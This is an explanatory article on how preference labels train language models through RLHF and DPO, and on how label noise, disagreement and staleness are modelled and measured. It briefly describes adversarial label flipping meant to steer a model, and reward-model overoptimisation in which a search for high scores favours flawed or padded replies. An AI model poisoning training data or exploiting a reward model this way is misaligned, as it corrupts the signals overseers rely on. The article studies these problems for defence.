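# Noisy and outdated preference labels: filtering, reweighting and refreshing the data that align language models

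## How preference labels train a language model

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to adjust a model that has already learned to predict text, so that its answers come closer to what people want from an assistant. Some labels are wrong or arbitrary, which makes the data noisy. All labels also age, because the model and its users change while the labels still describe the responses and tastes from the time of collection. Filtering, reweighting and refreshing the data address these problems, each at a particular step of the training procedure.

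Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training that follows text prediction into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Preference fine-tuning, which uses preference labels, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Developers rely on comparisons for preference fine-tuning because a reader can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one.

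### One pair, from prompt to label

In a prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise their slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests a single practice run and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. If a labeller reads both and picks the warmer reply, the prompt, the two replies and that choice make one preference pair, with the warm reply as the labelled winner (w) and the blunt one as the labelled loser (l).

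A preference label records which of two replies the labeller preferred, but not whether both were good or both were poor. Many labelling interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better", but Lambert notes that training commonly reduces the answer to a binary choice.

Labellers can also rank several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs from one ranking are not independent, because a single mistake can affect several of them. A labeller who ranks the best of nine responses last gets eight pairs wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues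 shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together in training.

The judge can also be a strong language model, as it is in most of the popular public datasets for this kind of training. Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the mix of human and machine labels behind the latest models is not public.

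### From choices to scores

Training needs numbers, and a label is only a choice. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests that also serves for ranking sports teams. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a judge preferring w to l depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

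The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the warm reply scores one point more than the blunt one, the chance that a judge prefers it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when the gap is three points. Adding five points to both scores does not change the probability.

Under this model, labellers can disagree even when one reply scores higher than the other. At a gap of one point, 27% of judgements favour the lower-scoring reply, and two labellers judging independently would agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). For comparison, the labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time across easy and hard pairs.

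Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model. This is typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They fit it by minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label. If the reward model already puts the warm reply one point ahead, our example pair costs 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the blunt reply, the same scores would cost 1.31. Each training step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

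The fitted model can then score responses that no labeller has read, though imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned carried over to new labellers.

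### RLHF and its penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model, which is called the policy here because it is a rule for producing a response to any prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The original pair about the presentation influences this stage only through the reward model. In this way, one labeller's choice, even a mistaken one, can affect the answers that many other anxious users receive.

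If the score were the only target, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, they maximise

average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses that the current policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as their distributions move apart. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. For example, if β is 0.1, a response that scores 2.0 and that training has made e⁵ (about 150) times more probable counts as 2.0 − 0.1 × 5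 = 1.5.

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to each token (a word or a piece of one) to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The penalty slows overoptimisation but cannot correct a score that is wrong because the labels were wrong.

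### DPO and the weight of a single pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from a known result. For any scoring function r, the policy that best balances score against penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

In words: take the starting model's probability for a response y, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it impractical to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the score instead:

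r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the margin h:

h = β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l))

The margin measures how far training has tilted the policy towards the labelled winner and away from the labelled loser, relative to the starting model. It is on the log-odds scale, so that σ(h) is the probability the policy implicitly gives to the label. The DPO loss for the pair is the reward-model loss with h in place of the score gap:

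−log σ(h)

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the warm reply by 4 and lowered that of the blunt one by 6. Then h = 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the implied chance of the label is again 73%. The margin would be the same if the log-probability had fallen by 2 for the warm reply and by 12 for the blunt one. According to Lambert, a known weakness of DPO is that it often lowers both probabilities, the rejected reply's by more, with effects on other responses that researchers do not fully understand.

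The slope of −log σ(h) with respect to h determines how strongly one pair affects the model. The derivative of σ(h) is σ(h) × σ(−h), so the chain rule gives −σ(h) × σ(−h) / σ(h), which is −σ(−h). A training step on the pair therefore raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a strength of σ(−h) times the constant β. The factor σ(−h) is the pair's gradient weight. The same algebra holds for a reward model, with h as its score gap and no β.

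| Margin h | Implied chance of the label, σ(h) | Loss | Gradient weight, σ(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When DPO begins from the starting model, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. As training goes on, pairs that the policy already orders as labelled lose weight, and pairs that it orders the other way gain weight. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. But the weight depends only on the margin, not on whether the label is right. A pair may have a large weight because the policy has not yet learned a correct label, or because the label is a flip, meaning that it names the wrong response as preferred. Most methods for noisy data try to distinguish these cases.

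Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed RLHF on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert interprets later comparisons as slightly favoring reinforcement learning, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simple to run and lets them change the data quickly.

### When the labels arrive, and who judges new responses

DPO in its original form trains offline, which means that developers collect the labels once, before training starts. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow* that nobody can ask the judge about a new pair during offline training. Periodic training works in rounds. In each round, developers train the policy, generate new responses with it, obtain judgements on those responses and add the new pairs to the pool for the next round. In online training, generation and judgement run continuously, so each update can use responses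 that the policy has just produced. Researchers use these terms loosely, and Dong and colleagues call their own procedure "online" although it proceeds in rounds.

Preference data are on-policy if the responses came from the current policy, and off-policy if they came from an older or different model. Training can make a policy very different from its earlier versions. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic training run in which responses were, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting model. Over a 250-token reply, that is a factor of only about 1.1 per token, but these small shifts add up to replies that the starting model would almost never have produced and that no labeller has judged.

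Developers can generate new responses without collecting new human judgements. In the panicking speaker example, the policy might, after some training, no longer produce anything like the two original replies. Developers can then do a response refresh, generating two new replies and letting the existing reward model or an automatic checker choose between them. They can also do a label refresh by showing people new replies and recording which ones they prefer today.

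Ordinary RLHF refreshes responses by design, since the policy generates new text throughout training and the reward model scores it. But the human labels used to train that reward model may be a year old. Ouyang and colleagues noted that labelling and training could alternate continuously, with new comparisons collected on the current best policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

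Almost anyone can afford response refresh. Dong and colleagues could not afford human feedback in every round, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to judge each new batch of responses. They cite earlier work in which similar loops beat offline training even when the preference model was trained on the same offline data. They conjecture that this happens because a model trained to judge responses usually generalises better than one trained to write them, so its judgments of unfamiliar text are still useful. Those judgments extrapolate from the old labels, however, so generating more responses will not reveal whether users have since come to want shorter and less soothing answers.

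Collecting new labels can reveal which old ones are outdated, but it is expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. The standard losses treat every label as correct, so anyone who trains on preferences has to decide which labels to trust and when to pay for new ones.

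## What counts as a noisy preference label

Calling a preference label noisy implies that a better label exists. In the simplest case, a labeller meant to choose one reply but clicked on the other. But researchers also call a label noisy when it records exactly what the labeller thought, if other people disagreed or the same person chose differently a few days later. Labels called noisy therefore include both mistakes to correct and information about what people want.

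### Six explanations for one label

Suppose that, of two replies to the panicking speaker, most labellers prefer the warm one and one labeller prefers the blunt one. That labeller's choice could have six different explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | If the same person judged again | What extra labels would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The labeller misread a reply or clicked on the wrong one | Probably a different choice | Outvote the mistake |
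| Close call | The replies are about equally good | Could go either way | Reveal a split near 50/50 |
| Ordinary variation in one person's choices | The labeller leans one way but not every time | Usually the favoured reply | Reveal how strong the lean is |
| Disagreement between people | Labellers want different things | The same choice | Reveal the split without removing it |
| Systematic bias | A feature such as length swayed the choice, whatever the quality | The same choice | Repeat the error |
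| Answer made up on the spot | The labeller had no view until the question came | Depends on wording and circumstances | Partly measure the question itself |

Labels assigned by mistake are the easiest to call noisy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates annotation errors, which are logically inconsistent, from disagreements, which reflect real ambiguity, and drops only the errors from training. Software can also cause errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of machine ratings. Correcting the ratings changed which response was preferred in nearly half of all examples.

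Close calls and ordinary variation tend to occur together, because people change their minds most easily when two replies seem about equally good. In a small retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Ordinary variation could explain this without any slips. For example, a person who picks a favourite 80% of the time on every pair would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Three days is a short time for tastes to change, but over months preference drift could produce the same pattern.

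People often disagree about which reply is better, even when each of them is sure. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Labellers diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and often found several causes for one disagreement. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in the replies, which one labeller may notice and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a labeller could reasonably prefer either the 356-word reply or the 53-word one.

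The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists verbosity bias, in which longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, in which a labeller prefers a fluent wrong answer. Someone who wants detail and someone who mistakes length for substance give the necklace pair the same label. A developer would need more evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the labeller still picks the longer reply when the extra text is padding. The two patterns can coexist, since Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length even though labels favour longer replies in aggregate.

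### Hard cases

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, contrast two pairs of replies. In the first, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM, and one reply changes the time to 2 PM. A labeller who prefers that reply has almost certainly made a mistake. In the second, one reply offers concrete help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues accept that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more, but in their example they treat the practical reply as the true preference, so the choices of labellers who value emotional validation count as noise.

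Nothing in the second pair establishes that true preference. On the evidence given, this is a disagreement between people. If the developer had told labellers to put practical help first, the label for empathy would be an error because it would depart from that standard. Without such an instruction, someone could equally call the practical choice noisy. The pair about the presentation has much the same structure, and its label favoured the warm reply.

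The same split could also arise because labellers interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one labeller may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both may rate consistently for months, so a retest will not expose the difference. The developer has a reason to keep both labels if the labellers disagree about what people need, but should rewrite the instructions if they have only understood them differently.

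An unclear prompt can also make labellers disagree. When a user in HelpSteer2 writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply describes the server in prose and the other imitates its command line. The prompt allows both readings, so preferring either reply isn't necessarily a mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

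### Three models of how labels flip

Methods for noisy data need a mathematical description of the errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe labelling in two stages. A person first chooses according to their true intention, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, and something such as a distraction may then flip the label. Write p for the chance that the true choice is reply A, and ε for the chance of a flip. The final label favours A if the person chose A and no flip followed, or if the person chose B and a flip followed. The observed chance p′ is therefore

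p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Noise is uniform if ε is the same for every pair. Researchers often add uniform noise deliberately so that they know which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in each pair independently, with a fixed probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%. Uniform noise is a reasonable model of stray clicks but a poor model of misreading, which should be more common with long or difficult replies.

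Noise is instance-dependent if ε varies with the prompt and the replies. Xu and colleagues estimate a flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the replies, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the scores that the policy implicitly gives the replies. The rate can also depend on the direction of the error. In CleanRM, Pan and colleagues use one rate for good replies labelled bad and another for bad replies labelled good. Separate rates can also represent a bias towards length. Suppose the longer reply is truly better in half of all pairs, and labellers wrongly choose it in 20% of the pairs where the shorter one is better but never make the opposite mistake. They then choose the longer reply in 60% of all pairs.

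Noise is adversarial if someone chooses which labels to change to steer or damage the model. Xu and colleagues mention malicious alteration as one source of flips. An attacker might reverse only the labels about one topic, so those labels could all be wrong even if the average flip rate is low. Uniform and instance-dependent flips both reverse a preference the person already had, so neither describes an answer made up on the spot.

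### Why the labels alone do not reveal the noise rate

Suppose 70% of labels favour reply A and 30% favour reply B. That split fits a true preference of 70% with no flips. It also fits a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 25%, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. It even fits a population that unanimously prefers A and mislabels 30% of the time. These numbers are an illustration, but the problem is general. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

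p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipped labels and weak preferences both bring the observed share closer to 50%. Another thousand labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't help decide between the three explanations. Which one is right matters for training, because under the Bradley-Terry model the score gap is 0.85 if the true preference is 70% and 2.2 if it is 90%.

Assuming that every pair has the same flip rate can narrow the possibilities. If that rate were 25%, no pair could show more than 75% of labels on one side, apart from chance variation, so one pair on which 95% of a large group agreed would rule it out. But if the rate varies by pair, agreement about the appointment at 10 AM gives no information about the flip rate for the pair on practical help and empathy.

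In CleanRM, Pan and colleagues note that flip rates for individual examples generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, and they add a few labels they assume are clean. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. This works well where the new labeller can check an answer. For the pair on help and empathy, the expert would add another opinion, and the estimated noise rate would depend on whose opinion it was.

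The noise rate also depends on how the true label is defined. Xu and colleagues allow p to take any value between 0 and 1, so a 70/30 split may contain no noise. In CleanRM, the true label is either 0 or 1. If that definition is applied to a pair, the whole 30% minority counts as noise.

### What published noise rates measure

Estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, differ widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put it at 38.97% in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which introduced a method called SelectiveRM. They used Cleanlab, a software library that takes a model's predicted probability for each label and flags labels that conflict with those predictions. Their estimate therefore measures disagreement with a model, and no person checked the flagged labels.

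The 38.97% is still harder to read as an error rate because the SelectiveRM paper treats each response separately, while a label in HH-RLHF compares two responses. The paper counts 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs. The blunt reply about the presentation can be a good answer and still lose to the warm one, and a model that sees it alone may reasonably rate it as good. The label and the prediction would then conflict although neither is wrong. Similar estimates are 3.58% for HelpSteer and 6.09% for UltraFeedback, which contain ratings of single responses, but 47.77% for SHP, which also consists of comparisons. A classifier that had learned nothing would conflict with about half the labels in a balanced dataset, so the figure for SHP may mostly reflect how little a single response reveals about its label. The 38.97% measures disagreement between the labels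 and a model, and the share of actual errors could be much lower.

*RLTHF* (2025) kept the pairs intact and trained a reward model on all the human labels. The model scored the rejected response higher in 25% of HH-RLHF pairs and in 20% of pairs in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reversing the labels on those pairs gave a better policy than training on the originals, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. Some of the improvement may have another cause, because labels that a model already predicts are easier to learn. This kind of check can also miss a bias that runs through the whole dataset, because the reward model learns the bias too.

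An outside judge avoids that circularity. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, flagged HH-RLHF pairs whose labels conflicted with those of similar prompts, then had a language model judge them. The judge confirmed errors 2.2 times as often among the flagged pairs as among randomly chosen ones. On the confirmed errors in the test set, alignment-trained models disagreed with the human label 73–83% of the time. That rose to 87–95% where judges from three families of language model all confirmed the error. This suggests that some of the single judge's verdicts were doubtful, so an error rate from one judge depends partly on which judge is used.

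People disagree with the HH-RLHF labels too. Wu's 50 participants agreed with them 56.1% of the time, and Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers and the original annotators agreed 63% of the time. Converting an agreement rate into an error rate requires further assumptions. For example, if the researchers were always right, 63% agreement would mean that 37% of the annotators' labels were wrong. If each pair had one correct label and both groups made independent errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 25%. If nobody made errors but people's real preferences split 75/25 on every pair, two people would still agree about 63% of the time.

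Agreement between raters in recent datasets depends heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which argument was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, close to chance. In *DramaGrow* (2026), five raters compared versions of drama scripts. They were unanimous on 54 of 96 pairs and split three to two on 21. On average, two raters agreed on roughly three-quarters of the pairs.

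How to interpret an agreement rate also depends on the number of options. *SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators choose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, two agreed on 53%, and all differed on 8%. Any two annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time on average, nearly the same as for persuasiveness, but random guessing among four labels would give only 25%. High agreement also doesn't prove that labels are accurate. For *TaP* (2025), people and language models labelled the same 300 pairs of responses. The language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, far more often than the people did, but this could come from shared habits or from correct judgements.

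### The argument that a true label exists

Ghafouri and colleagues say the usual treatment of noise rests on three assumptions: people have preferences about responses, the labelling task captures them, and combining labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They also list stability as a condition for this to work.

1. The labeller has a preference between the two replies, or standards that settle the matter, before the question comes.
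2. The preference is stable, so the labeller would choose the same way on another day or under an equivalent wording.
3. The task records that preference, apart from occasional errors.
4. Labellers share the preference and their errors are independent, so combining enough labels cancels the errors.

If all four premises hold, a true label exists and any label that differs from it is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same assumption, that each label is a noisy sample of a stable target, and proposes that labels may instead differ because the rater's state shifts. The premises are plausible for the 10 AM appointment, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks with clear differences in quality satisfy them.

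The assumption that people share a preference fails most visibly. Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved taste or unclear prompts, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also describes some preferences as ill-defined or not universal, even under structured labelling rules. One can still make the weaker argument that each person has a true label of their own, and that a developer could estimate how many people hold each preference.

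The objection from constructed preferences goes further by questioning whether each person has a stable preference at all. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when asked again months later. Later research found that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these constructed preferences, which carry some information, from non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a view.

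Ghafouri and colleagues studied inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate model responses out of 100. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classify this as a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. They classify this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. Among 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, they found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 failures of the task or of attention, and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

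These proportions describe cases selected for inconsistency, so they do not mean that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether the content could support a preference. A person who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still choose consistently between two replies. The retest with ten people is closer to ordinary preference labelling, and most choices in it stayed the same.

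Wording can also change an answer. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate content as less harmful, so averaging their ratings would not cancel out the error.

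Wu asked participants to choose between two replies and then explain their choice. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one, to test whether they would notice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an account of why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus, praised the other reply as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet. These results are weaker evidence against real preferences than they appear, because the explanation page showed only one reply, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text, and some of their explanations still matched their original choice. But the study suggests that asking for a reason is a poor way to check a label.

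Defenders of the standard view can answer that a preference need not be fixed to be useful. If someone chooses A in 75% of situations, a developer can train on that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but argue that it fails for non-attitudes, where there is no preference to estimate, and for variation caused by wording or presentation order, which the language model should not learn. A more complex statistical model could include those effects, but someone would still have to decide which of them belong to the preference.

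Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as a simpler explanation for the odd ratings, because the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the content and framing of the prompt. They leave open how common non-attitudes are in RLHF data generally, since the most widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same response by the same person.

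## How label errors harm the trained model

Label errors may cancel out in a dataset of a hundred thousand preference pairs. If one labeller wrongly prefers the reply that moves the 10 AM appointment to 2 PM, the model also learns from other labellers who judged similar pairs correctly. This averaging depends on errors occurring regardless of a pair's content, on there being enough data for chance errors to balance, and on the model learning patterns shared by many pairs without memorising individual labels.

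### What survives when errors average out

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived in *ROPO* what DPO learns in this ideal case. If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, the policy's implied preference for reply A settles at the observed share of labels for A, p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the true preference. As long as ε is below one half, p′ is on the same side of 50% as p, so the model still ranks the two replies correctly. But the preference it learns is weaker, as the following illustration shows for two pairs.

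| Noise rate ε | Learned preference if the true one is 80% | Score gap | Learned preference if the true one is 99% | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 99% | 4.60 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 89% | 2.11 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 79% | 1.35 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Flipped labels shrink the score gaps for strong preferences more than those for weak ones. Without flips, the gap for the clearer pair is 3.3 times as large as the other. With 20% of labels flipped, it is 1.8 times as large, so the model partly loses the distinction between a serious mistake and a moderately worse answer. Lowering the RLHF penalty constant β would not restore the original ratio. It could offset the flips only if they shrank every gap by the same factor, since halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β.

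Experiments with reward models are consistent with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found them fairly robust to random flips, although their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the accuracy of a reward model with 86 million parameters fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and it stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. Monitoring only accuracy would have missed most of the change, because flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%.

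As label noise increases, reward models keep ranking responses correctly for longest where the better answer is clear. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data with some random labels, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. Average accuracy was 84.3% without added noise, 80.4% with 25% random labels and 75.7% with 50%. Some random labels are right by chance, so the actual error rates were lower. Between 25% and 75% random labels, accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 67.8% to 54.8%, close to guessing, while accuracy on safety questions fell from 88.5% to 74.3%.

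### How much data averaging takes

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies their average signal by 1 − 2ε but does not reduce their random scatter. The scatter of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to measure the weakened signal equally well. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

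Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived the same dependence for DPO and two related losses. They represent each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, using the model's internal representation. Prompts for which one answer is right form one cluster, and prompts for which the other answer is right form a second. Write N for the number of training pairs, d for the number of dimensions and γ for how tightly the points are concentrated. If the clusters are far enough apart and the noise rate stays below

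½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

for some constant C, then with high probability the model misorders at most a share of new pairs proportional to exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))). With thousands of dimensions and concentrated clusters, that share is close to zero. Accuracy therefore barely changes over a range of noise rates, and as noise approaches 50% it falls roughly in a straight line towards chance. Looser clusters shorten the flat part, and more data lengthen it.

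Im and Li checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with datasets of statements about particular behaviours. The model's representations separated statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate) much more clearly than statements about "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy on the acausal trades held at higher noise rates. An instruction-tuned version separated both sets better and stayed accurate with more flipped labels, while a smaller model did worse on both measures. Enough data for one model may therefore be too little for another.

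The theorem covers only short training runs and single-token responses. It also predicts how often a model ranks two answers correctly, which is easier than writing a good answer.

### When flips follow the content

More data help only if the errors are spread evenly across different kinds of pairs. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about 90% of the labels on every kind of pair are right. But if 800 of them fall on the 1,000 pairs in which a short reply answers the question and a long one adds padding, 80% of the labels on those pairs favour the padded reply. The factor 1 − 2ε is negative for that group, since ε is 0.8, and collecting more labels in the same way only makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

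Wu compared scattered and concentrated label errors at the same overall rate of 30%. Flipping labels at random changed which response the smaller reward model preferred on 20% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% of training pairs with the widest score gaps changed its preference on 23% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the narrowest gaps changed it on 40%, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Xu and colleagues made the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, and they also saw the accuracy of DPO and other standard methods drop sharply as flips increased.

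### Memorised flips and DPO's gradient

Label errors also fail to average out if the model fits each label individually. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so a large model can lower its loss by memorising flipped labels as well as by learning general patterns.

DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−h), where h is the implicit reward margin in favor of the labeled preference, so a wrong label has more influence when the policy's implicit reward favors the other response. A pair with h = −3 gets a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the 0.05 for a pair with h = 3. In an illustrative batch of 100 pairs, ten flipped labels at h = −3 have a combined weight of 9.5 and ninety correct labels at h = 3 have 4.3, so a tenth of the pairs supplies more than two thirds of the weight.

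This weighting also produces the shrinkage in the ideal case. Suppose everyone prefers the same kind of reply and 20% of the labels are flipped. The pulls balance when the policy gives the right reply a probability of 80%, because out of every 100 labels, the 80 correct ones with a weight of 0.2 offset the 20 flipped ones with a weight of 0.8. If the policy can distinguish the flipped pairs from the others, the pulls no longer have to balance, and it can keep adjusting to the peculiarities of each flipped pair until it favors the reply that was wrongly labeled as better.

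Liang and colleagues saw signs of this in Llama-2-7B, which they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. On the original labels, the model's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass through the data to 53.6% after two. With 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three. The losses on flipped and unflipped pairs also became more alike during training, as one would expect if the model was memorising the flipped labels.

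In *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the 30% of pairs in each batch with the largest gradients supplied a growing share of the total gradient during a three-pass DPO run, while accuracy on validation pairs stalled or fell. Liu and colleagues call this gradient dominance. These pairs do not necessarily have flipped labels, because correctly labeled pairs that the policy has not yet learned also produce large gradients.

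### How a search for high scores magnifies errors

In RLHF, a reward model that has learned from flipped labels can do damage even if it orders nearly all ordinary pairs correctly. Suppose it gives its top score to a bad kind of reply that the policy writes once in a hundred attempts. Such replies would hardly affect accuracy on a test set. But if the developer generates 64 replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), a bad reply will appear and be chosen for 47% of prompts. Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring replies, and it makes the ones it finds more common.

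Wu ran a best-of-N test on 200 prompts with reward models trained on different shares of flipped labels, using the model trained on the original labels as a simulated annotator. As flips increased, choosing among more replies improved the simulated annotator's scores less, and at 50% it didn't improve them at all. Yet every flawed reward model's own scores rose as the number of replies grew. Flips also strengthened the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, so choosing the highest-scoring replies would increasingly have favored long ones.

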